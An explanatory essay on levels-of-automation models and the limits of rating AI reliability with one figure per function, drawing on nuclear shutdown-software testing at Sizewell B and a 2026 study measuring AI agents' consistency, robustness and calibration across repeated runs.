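# Uneven AI competence and the limits of rating reliability function by function

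## How levels-of-automation models use a reliability figure

Levels-of-automation models are tools for deciding how much authority to give a machine over a piece of work. They come from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, and engineers have applied them to aircraft, power plants and cars. A newer case would be an online shop with an AI system that can handle refund requests. The shop could let the system look up orders and leave every decision to its staff. It could also have the system propose each refund for an employee to approve, or let it pay customers without review until the weekly accounts come in.

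Issuing refunds is a function, meaning a kind of work that can be given to a person or a machine, like diagnosing patients or steering a car. The shop is choosing a level of automation for that function, meaning how much of it the machine carries out without a person's decision, from fully manual to fully automatic. Before choosing, the manager would want to know the system's reliability, which is the probability that it does what its users require under stated conditions of use. Suppose the system makes 997 correct decisions in a trial of 1,000. The manager now has a per-function rating, a single reliability figure for the whole function, and may well think that .997 is enough information to choose the level.

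A single reliability figure can sometimes guide the choice of automation level for a machine with one narrow job. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is harder to rate because the same model can issue refunds, draft contracts and write software. Its capability is also jagged, a term that caught on after a 2023 study of management consultants. It performs strongly on some tasks and fails on others that look similar or no harder to a person. A refund system might apply a forty-page returns policy correctly, then pay one customer twice because the second request quoted a different order number. Whether one figure can guide the choice of level for such a system depends partly on the figure's role in levels-of-automation models, which is smaller than a manager might suppose.

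### The model of 2000

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank started this line of work at MIT in 1978 with a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale had one dimension, from human control to computer control. Later writers still start from the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which split the work itself into four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Later writers often call these classes stages, which is the safer term here because "function" already means a whole job, such as refunds.

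In the shop, the system fetches the order and the customer's message (acquisition), works out whether the return falls within the policy (analysis), picks an outcome (decision) and moves the money (action). A designer sets a level for each stage separately. The shop could automate the lookup and the analysis almost completely, hold the decision down to a suggestion, and let the payment run by itself once an employee has said yes. The ten-point scale applies mainly to the decision stage. Reworded, it runs like this:

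| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
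| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |

The big change for the shop comes between level 5, where the money goes out only after an employee approves, and level 6, where it goes out unless an employee objects in time.

A designer first asks what to automate, sorts the candidate work into the four stages, and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then evaluates how these levels would affect the people doing the work, which Parasuraman and his co-authors treat as the primary test. The effects to check are changes in mental workload, changes in situation awareness (a person's current grasp of what is going on), complacency, and the loss of skills that people no longer practice. If the provisional levels do badly, the designer changes them and tests again. Once they pass, the designer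 applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. A bad result there starts another round.

Designers consider reliability late in this procedure, but the 2000 paper treats it as important. Automation that keeps failing does not reduce workload, because someone has to keep checking it, and operators who lose trust in it stop using it. So the benefits a designer finds in the primary test hold only if the automation is reliable enough.

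Parasuraman and colleagues define risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. At a reliability of .997, the probability of an error is .003. If the average refund is $50, and the shop loses that amount when it pays one wrongly, the risk is 15 cents a request. Few shops would pay an employee to check every request to avoid an average loss of 15 cents. Parasuraman and colleagues accept a high level of automation for the decision when the risk is low, but generally favor a lower level when it is high, except in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

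### What the authors said about the number

Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of sums like the one above, which are tempting to do with a figure like .997. They wrote that such a figure looks like hard data but is an estimate of a mean, and that designers need to know the variance around that mean, which can be considerable.

They do not develop the point further. For a single outcome that is either right or wrong, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which can be calculated from the mean and so adds no information. Variance becomes informative when the chance of failure differs between situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the shop's requests are routine and the system gets one in a thousand of them wrong, while the other 5% are disputes and it gets 41 in a thousand of those wrong. The overall failure rate is .95 × .001 + .05 × .041, or .003, so the rating is still .997. Now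 let the routine refunds average $30 and the disputed ones $430. The average refund is still $50, but the expected loss per request is .95 × .001 × $30 + .05 × .041 × $430, or about 91 cents, six times the manager's estimate. The trial results were correct, but multiplying the average failure rate by the average refund does not account for errors being more common on the larger refunds.

Parasuraman and colleagues add that the software in many systems is too large and complex to test for every possible fault, especially faults from its interaction with surrounding equipment. They also doubt that probability can always describe reliability. Automation can fail without malfunctioning, because its designer built in an assumption that does not hold in the situation at hand. The refund system that pays twice may be working as designed, on the assumption that each purchase has one order number.

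In a much graver example from aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, took its reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. A failure rate for the software alone would have missed the danger, which lay in the sensor, the manual and the training. More recently, Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* also places failures within a whole system of several people and several machine components, of which the automation is one.

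It would therefore be unfair to blame the 2000 model for the per-function rating. A manager who chooses a level of automation directly from the .997 figure treats a secondary criterion as the primary one, merges four stages into one, and leaves out the paper's warnings about the figure. The cases in the following sections test this simplified use of the model.

The simplification is easy to make, partly because current schemes often give a whole task one level. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will grant to AI, adopts a five-level scale from the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. It uses this single scale instead of the four stages so that levels stay comparable across very different kinds of software work. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), which covers AI agents in cars, likewise works function by function and describes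 each function by characteristics such as safety risk, urgency, complexity and the trust a user would need to have. This is a sensible way to compare tasks, but it can hide differences in how well a machine performs each part of a task. A system may be excellent at analyzing a refund request and poor at choosing the outcome, yet one level and one figure have to cover both.

Some schemes go further and reduce the degree of automation to a single number. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), decision authority scores 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. A second score, from 0 to 1, rises as the system becomes harder for people to override, and a third, on the same scale, rises as they take longer to detect a failure. The overall degree of automation is the highest of the three. Say the shop's refund system decides alone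 (1), staff can easily reverse a payment (0.2) and they notice errors within minutes (0.1). The choice of formula then matters a great deal, because the maximum is 1, the average is about 0.43 and the product is 0.02. Using the maximum is a fair precaution, since one weak point may be enough to let harm through unchecked, and the paper calls for empirical tests of how much the choice matters.

### Critics and defenders

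In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), Canellas and Haga object that levels of automation rest on a single, static definition of what the automation can do. They criticize the six-level standard for automated driving, from 0 to 5, that the engineering body SAE International publishes and US regulators have adopted. They point to a clause stating that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A car's level is therefore not evidence of how often the car gets things right. The levels also leave the driver to do whatever the machine cannot. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times, ready to take over at once, but researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up that kind of monitoring for long.

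A second complaint, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) make in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that the models depend on human performance data that largely do not exist and, in the words of a 1985 prediction they quote, "probably never will". They checked the 18 experiments in an earlier meta-analysis on degrees of automation and found only four with participants other than students. To these they added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Across the five studies they list 15 rank correlations between the degree of automation and some measure of performance, workload or situation awareness, and 12 of them are zero. Five studies are little evidence for any conclusion, and a zero can mean that an experiment was too small to find the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that the meta-analysis supports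 levels as a guide for simple work, but their result casts doubt on using a level to predict how people will perform complex work.

Some evidence from practice supports critics of levels of automation. Several airlines wrote policies around rigid levels and then dropped them, according to a working-group report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in ways that do not form a scale from low to high automation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether any of the engineers present found the levels useful, and none said yes.

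The critic who deals most directly with AI is Mica Endsley, a co-author of the five-level scale that the developer study borrowed. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, takes up Lisanne Bainbridge's argument of 1983 that automation can make the human's job harder and more crucial, and adds several problems peculiar to systems that learn from data. People have to form their picture of such a system from experience, since it has no legible rules, and the picture goes out of date when the system changes. Its weak spots are hidden, often from its developers too. Endsley also restates an older finding, the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice trouble and to be able to take over. This is awkward for the refund shop. Raising the system from .98 to .997 leaves fewer errors for the approving employee to catch, but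 probably also a less attentive employee, so the reliability of the pair may improve by less than the reliability of the machine. (Endsley's low opinion of what AI could do dates from the first months of ChatGPT, and events have overtaken it. The points about people do not depend on it.)

Several critics have proposed replacements. Shneiderman proposes replacing the single scale with two separate dimensions, human control and computer automation, so that a design can score high on both. In the "co-active design" of Matthew Johnson and co-authors, the designer first works out how the person and the machine depend on each other, then decides what to automate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) keeps the levels but treats the choice among them as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. Its five levels name the user's role, from operator through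 collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On this view, a shop may keep an employee as approver however good the system's score is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' own AI agents into risk tiers, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

The defenders mostly reply that levels are a design aid and that the critics are judging them as something else. David Kaber, whose 2018 article prompted a special journal issue on the subject, concedes that the evidence is inconsistent but finds levels "handy" and the best thing human factors researchers have to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning retort that a model with poor predictive value cannot be very handy. Kaber's later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), assigns the original levels to the concept stage of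 a project, where they help find feasible ways of dividing the work, and uses other methods as the design becomes more detailed. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model he co-wrote and suggests ways to simplify and elaborate it to meet Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Sheridan defends the levels least. He has said that they were never "a prescription for designing automation", and EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that making a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

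The defense is good for a rough aid to early sketches, which does not need to predict performance to the third decimal place. Most of the criticism is weak against such a modest claim. But the defense does not apply to the manager with the .997, who is past the sketching stage and about to hand over the shop's money based on that number. Neither Kaber nor Sheridan defends using levels this way.

### Three assumptions behind a per-function rating

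The manager's reasoning goes through if three things are true, and each of them can fail independently of the others.

A single reliability figure has to describe the whole function. The system can be better at some refunds than others, as long as its average is a fair guide to how it will handle the requests the shop actually gets and to what its errors will cost. That assumption failed in the worked example because there were two kinds of request, and errors on one cost far more than errors on the other. The manager could at least have sorted those requests into routine and disputed in advance. Jagged capability makes the problem worse because hard cases can look just like easy ones, so nobody knows how to separate them.

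The figure can also become outdated, even if the system never changes. If a faulty batch of kettles pushes disputes from 5% of requests to 15%, the overall failure rate rises from .003 to .007, because the shop's operational profile (how often each kind of request occurs in its work) has shifted. The system may well change too. A provider can replace the model behind a service without telling the people who use it (a silent update), and the trial that produced the .997 then describes a product that is no longer running. Endsley recommends testing the effect of changes with human users before each deployment. This is sound advice for a company that controls its own deployments, but a shop that rents a model from a provider may not learn that a new version has been deployed.

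The people who rely on the system have to know how reliable it is. The person who approves refunds may not have seen the trial, and works from an impression. Researchers call the match between confidence and the actual rate of success calibration, and there are reasons to expect it to be poor here. Endsley notes that when an AI system answers in fluent, confident language, it removes the cues people normally use to decide how far to believe it, such as the source of a claim or signs of conflicting data. People are also poor judges of their own alertness. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. If the shop's staff believe the system's reliability is .997 when it is only .959 on disputed orders, they will approve the payments that most need a second look without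 checking them.

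## A reactor shutdown system, where a reliability figure works

A per-function rating is most useful for a machine with one job, a fixed program and a clear difference between success and failure. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, nearly fits this description. Sensors send it readings such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow. If a pipe breaks and the reactor starts to lose coolant, the software has to shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state. Engineers call each occasion when the software has to do this a demand.

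At Sizewell B, the automatic safety system has prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes after it detects a possible hazard, and the operators cannot override a shutdown during that time (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). They can help, for instance by switching in extra cooling, but the engineers have to show that the plant would be safe without them. This degree of authority is level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale of the 2000 model.

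The original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood (2000) recounts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the experts who assessed the software had evidence about how its makers produced it, a computer-aided analysis of its 100,000 lines of code, and the results of intensive testing. They agreed that this evidence supported a figure of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that 1 in 1,000 was good enough, partly because a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the software. The tests alone could not provide a reliability figure because they were not a fair sample of the demands the plant would face.

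The utility also volunteered a statistical test, separate from the licensing process. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the plan without naming the station. A simulator would present 5,000 realistic demands, and the software would have to handle every one correctly. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the same numbers for Sizewell B and reports that the final version of the software went through the 5,000 demands. So even in this favorable case, the reliability figure did not set the level of automation alone, but supported a decision that rested on other evidence and on a second shutdown system.

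### Why a fixed program needs a probability

Given the same inputs and starting state, a fixed program always does the same thing, so it either handles a particular demand or it does not. But nobody knows which demands will come next, or which possible demands would expose a fault. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives these two unknowns as the reason for treating software failure as a matter of probability.

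The operational profile gives the probability of each demand. Littlewood and Wright explain that engineers built the reactor's profile in two steps. First, the engineers listed scenarios, such as a pipe break that causes a loss of coolant, and worked out how likely each was. Then they did the same for the details within each scenario, such as the size and location of the break. A computer could then generate a test by drawing a scenario and its details at random and simulating the resulting sensor readings.

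The probability of failure on demand is a sum over all possible demands:

PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next demand is *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. The sum counts only dangerous failures, so it excludes needless shutdowns, although they cost money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program misses slow leaks from one pipe and handles everything else. If those leaks make up 4 in every 10,000 demands, the probability of failure on demand is .0004, well below the target. At another plant the same pipe corrodes easily, and slow leaks make up 40 in every 10,000 demands. There, the same program has a failure probability of .004, four times the target.

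Counting bugs is therefore a poor way to judge reliability. A study of large IBM software products in the 1980s found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

### How many tests the claim needs

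If the true probability of failure is *q* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%. For small *q*, (1 − *q*)^*n* is very close to *e*^(−*nq*), so *nq* is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the bound is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A system that failed one demand in 1,000 would get through 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

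| Claim | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Sizewell's 5,000 demands were therefore slightly more than the 99% claim required. Littlewood's paper seems to link the 46,000-demand test to Sizewell, but the other accounts agree on 5,000. In 2017, the plan for Hinkley Point C, a newer station in the west of England, was to run 50,000 tests on the final release of the software, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If all of them succeed, the 99% bound will be a little under 1 in 10,000.

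The arithmetic depends on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The tests must include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in real operation, one test must not affect another, and the testers must notice every failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, with no failures. EDF Energy (2024), the company that runs Britain's nuclear stations, still describes statistical testing in much the same terms.

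A shutdown system meets these conditions unusually well. Nuclear engineers have spent decades studying what can go wrong in a reactor. Operators normally reset the software after each shutdown, so it starts every demand from the same state. Failures are easy to spot because every simulated accident in the test should end in a shutdown. If the program failed a test, engineers would correct it and test it again.

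Testers still have to use some judgment. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested a control system that can shut down a research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. They drew 10,000 test cases from 200 accident scenarios according to how often each scenario should occur, and no test exposed a fault in the program. One test appeared to fail, but they could not reproduce the failure and traced it to the test equipment. A few shutdown signals came early or late, which they attributed to imprecise input and output hardware. These explanations are plausible, but when the claimed failure rate is a few in 10,000, discounting even one apparent failure matters a good deal.

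Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the bound as the actual failure rate, because a 99% bound of 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is higher, possibly much higher. They prefer to ask how likely the system is to handle its next demands without failure. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence that the system will handle the next 46 demands without failure, but only 82% confidence for the next 1,000. This is reassuring for a reactor, where demands come far apart, but less so for a busy shop, which could handle 1,000 refund requests in a week.

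### One rating for two kinds of request

The sum for the reactor also works for a function such as refunds, with one change. An AI system may get some requests of a given kind right and others wrong, so *F* becomes a failure rate between 0 and 1 for each kind. The rating for the whole function is then an average, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

Suppose a refund system handles 99% of routine requests correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. At a shop where 95% of requests are routine, it handles 96.05% of all requests correctly (.95 × .99 + .05 × .40). At a used-furniture dealer where half of the requests are unusual, the same system handles only 69.5% correctly (.50 × .99 + .50 × .40). A vendor who advertised the system as "96% accurate" would mislead the dealer, even though the figure is true for the first shop.

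The figure can also mislead the first shop if mistakes on unusual requests cost more, as they did with the disputed refunds earlier. If a routine error costs $1 and an unusual one $100, multiplying the average error rate by the average cost of an error across all requests gives .0395 × $5.95, or about 24 cents per request. The true expected cost is .95 × .01 × $1 + .05 × .60 × $100, or about $3.01. The same shortcut is proportionally closer for the furniture dealer, giving about $15 per request against a true cost of $30. The estimate is worse for the shop with the better rating because its many routine requests lower both averages.

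Real scores can differ this much within what sounds like one function. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked equal numbers of both kinds of question would see about 73% accuracy. If 95% of the questions were like the easier set, the user would see about 89%. These mixes are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that either matches a real user's work.

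A change in use can also undermine a reliability claim for a system that has never failed a test. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) consider an example with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes of demand. One class is so rare that it gets only six tests. The 95% bound on the failure rate for the whole system is 1 in 1,000, but it rises to 40 in 1,000 if the rare class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%. Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that class, and this uncertainty has little effect on the overall bound until the class becomes more common.

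In this example, fairly few extra tests fix the problem. Another 300 tests of the rare class lower the bound to about 2 in 1,000, and 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in all, restore the original claim. Engineers can only do this if they know which classes exist and roughly how much their frequencies might change.

### Defining the functions more finely

The obvious reply is that "refunds" covers more than one function, so the shop should rate routine and unusual requests separately, automate the routine ones and give the rest to its staff. This works very well in the example, where the $3 loss disappears and errors cost the first shop only about a cent per routine request. Levels-of-automation models have always let designers divide work this way, and a poor rating on one part is a good reason to do so.

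The number of tests needed depends on what the shop wants to claim. To show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 for each of 50 kinds of request, the shop would need to run 3,000 tests of each kind, or 150,000 altogether, with no failures. But a kind with a higher failure rate could still pass all its tests by luck. To keep the chance of this happening for even one of the 50 kinds below 5%, the shop would need about 6,900 tests of each kind, or 345,000 altogether.

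Far fewer tests are needed if the claim covers only the system as a whole. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) consider 50 very rare classes of demand that might be slightly more common than expected. Five tests of each class are enough to keep the overall figure valid, which adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 already needed for a claim at 99% confidence. But after five tests of one class without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that class's failure rate is still 45%. A shop that wants to choose a level of automation for each kind of request therefore cannot rely on the overall figure.

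The shop might reasonably accept a lower standard than a reactor's. A limit of 1 in 100 takes 300 tests of each kind, or 15,000 in all. The shop may have to accept a lower standard, because a system that is 99% correct on routine requests would fail about 30 of 3,000 routine tests, and no amount of testing could support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for it. In that case the shop can estimate the failure rate from the proportion of tests that fail.

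Running the tests is usually easy, but someone also has to know the right answer to each one. This is simple when every test should end in a shutdown. For a refund request, an experienced employee may have to read the messages and check the policy. At two minutes each, 150,000 requests would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The requests must also be independent. If the testers produce 3,000 requests by changing the names and dates in 30 templates, they learn much less than they would from 3,000 independent requests.

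A harder problem is recognizing the kinds in advance. Reactor engineers can list the events that might threaten the plant, and a pump failure and a broken pipe produce different sensor readings. In a shop, an employee or another program has to decide whether each request is routine before anyone knows whether the system will get it right. Suppose this sorting step mistakes one in ten unusual requests for routine ones, and the system handles those badly. The loss from its errors is then about 31 cents per request the shop receives, a tenth of the original $3.01, so the sorting is well worth doing. But 30 of those 31 cents come from unusual requests that the shop believed were routine. The measured rating for "routine" refunds would be 98.7%, almost the same as the 99% the system achieves on requests that really are routine.

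A narrower definition may not make the cases inside it alike, either. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, by as much as 76 percentage points. Two requests can therefore belong to the same kind by any sensible description and still have very different chances of success. Newer models may be less sensitive to format, and the experiment does not show how often real users would use the formats that lower accuracy.

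### What earlier tests are worth after a change

If only the pattern of use changes, the old tests are still valid evidence about the program. An engineer can reweight them to fit the new profile, as in the example with the rare class, and add more where there are too few. In 2000 Littlewood thought it was not yet possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Bishop and Povyakalo's method makes this partly possible, as long as the new environment contains the same classes of demand in different proportions.

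Changes to the program are harder to allow for. Suppose the shutdown software fails a test and its developers fix the fault. A regulator might treat the repaired program as new and set the same test again, giving no credit for earlier successes. This sounds strict, but Littlewood and Wright show that it can be too lenient, because it also ignores what the failure suggests about the quality of the software. In their calculation a new system needs 4,602 clean tests for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000. After one failure and a repair, the number of further clean tests depends on when the failure came:

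| Test on which the failure came | Further clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

An early failure makes the next test longer than the original, while a late one makes it shorter because thousands of earlier successes still count. Littlewood and Wright are uneasy about the shorter test, and for critical systems they prefer a rule based on the chance of surviving future demands. Under one version of that rule, a failure on the 4,602nd test would require another 4,627 tests without a failure.

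Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate no worse than before, and Littlewood and Wright admit that this is not cautious enough. A bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and tests run before the repair contain no information about that fault. The cautious approach therefore counts the old version's failures against the new one but gives no credit for its successes. For the same reason, the Hinkley Point C plan specifies testing the final release. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) inspected the testing in Germany that March, it noted that version 2 of the software was effectively the one for delivery. Successful tests of an earlier version would have been useful to the developers, but they could not have replaced a statistical test of the version that would protect the plant.

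The case for carrying over old successes is even weaker when a provider replaces the AI model behind a service. A repair to shutdown software may change a few lines, which engineers can examine, but a new model may behave differently on any request. A good record with earlier models is somewhat reassuring, but Littlewood points out that even extensive evidence about a development process would only show how reliable its products are on average, and the next one could be better or worse.

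The test materials carry over to a new model more safely than the results. The shop can keep its operational profile if its customers have not changed. It can also keep its collection of requests with agreed answers if its refund policy has not changed and the provider has not trained the new model on that collection. A computer can compare each new refund decision with the stored answer, so a retest may take hours, whereas the first test took years of staff time. Reusing the materials saves much less time for work such as drafting contracts, because the new model will word each clause differently and a lawyer may have to read every draft again.

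## AI agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can take actions along the way, such as searching the web or changing a booking. It is less predictable than the shutdown software at Sizewell B, which responds in the same way whenever it receives the same readings from the same starting state, so that repeating a test reveals little. An agent may approve a refund request on three attempts and refuse the identical request on two others. A single rating for refunds counts how many of those five decisions were right, but does not show that all five concerned the same customer and claim.

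In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models repeatedly on two sets of tasks. They call the share of successful runs "accuracy", the closest equivalent to a per-function rating. "Reliability" is their term for a broader set of properties, including whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result.

### Two agents that both score 80%

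Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times. One always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20. The other has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but once the first agent has solved a task, its owner can count on it to solve that task again, while the second has only a 33% chance of solving a given task five times in a row (0.8⁵).

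Outcome consistency measures how far a system gives the same result, success or failure, when the same task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as an average over tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share of runs on a particular task that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at .25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by .25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The first agent has a consistency of 1, and the second has (2 × .8 − 1)², or .36.

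With five runs per task, the measured score tends to be slightly too high. The second agent would average about .49 because it would succeed in all five runs of some tasks by luck, and an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average .20. The preprint's formula made scores too low by giving zero to every task with a mixed result, even four successes and one failure, until four readers pointed out the mistake. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, explains the correction.

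Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first agent, since its owner can find the tasks it fails and either fix the problem or keep those tasks away from it. That works if the owner can recognize such tasks in advance, which jagged capability makes difficult. But if the second agent's failures are independent, the shop could run each request five times before paying anyone and take the majority decision, which would be right 94% of the time. The first agent would repeat its 20 mistakes however often the shop ran it.

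### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026. Each worked on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions in the version Rabanser and colleagues used, and answering them can require web searches, calculations and reading attached files. The agent's answer, usually a short fact, has to match the correct one. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

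They grouped their twelve measures under four headings:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Five rewordings of every task, injected faults, and changes to data formats |
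| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success | A confidence rating from 0 to 100, which the agent gave after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the result was | Another AI model, GPT-4o, read the records |

For the repeated runs, the team switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it. Some variation remained, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change slightly with how busy the server is, and one different word early in a task can change what the agent does next. The rewordings imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. The format changes imitated those a software update might bring, such as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00.

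Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after rewording would score 0.90.

Predictability covers both calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But because its ratings are all the same, they can't help the shop decide which refunds an employee should check. That requires discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

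The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because averaging across thousands of harmless runs could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Small gains over two years

Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, but the overall reliability score ranges only from .69 to .87. Rabanser and colleagues describe the improvement in reliability over 24 months as small. It was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

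The separate measures are more informative than the overall score, which makes progress look slower than it was. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and the lowest-ranked agent already scored .92 on it and the highest-ranked .94, so there was little left to gain. Between the same two agents, consistency rose from .72 to .82 and predictability from .43 to .84. The predictability score is hard to interpret, though, because its formula rates an accurate agent higher than a mediocre one even when both judge their own success rates perfectly.

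Outcome consistency ranged from .55 to .87. The most accurate agent scored .85, so about 16% to 23% of its tasks must have had both successes and failures across five runs, depending on how evenly the runs split. For the agent that scored .55, the share was between 47% and 70%. All of the τ-bench tasks belong to one business function, airline customer service, but a typical agent succeeded at some every time, failed some every time, and had mixed results on others.

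An agent can score high on consistency by failing regularly, which is the main reason the least accurate agent on the tracker scored .80. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results for that model, lists an accuracy of 20.5% on the checked τ-bench tasks and an outcome consistency of .76. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order, which would complicate an audit even when the result was right.

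Most agents coped well with technical faults, but this test may have been too easy. The team injected a fault into one in five tool calls, but in their published pseudocode an automatic retry loop clears about nine in ten of those faults before they reach the agent, so only about 2% of calls end in an error. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. Most of the leading models handled it on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent on the open web may begin a different search and never recover.

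Recent models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, but results were more mixed for discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that most models' confidence ratings were still no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The ratings were more useful on GAIA, but they had not improved noticeably, and they had become worse in some of the newest models. On the tracker, the most accurate agent had a discrimination score of .54. At that level, a shop that had an employee check the refunds with the lowest confidence ratings would catch few more mistakes than if it picked refunds at random.

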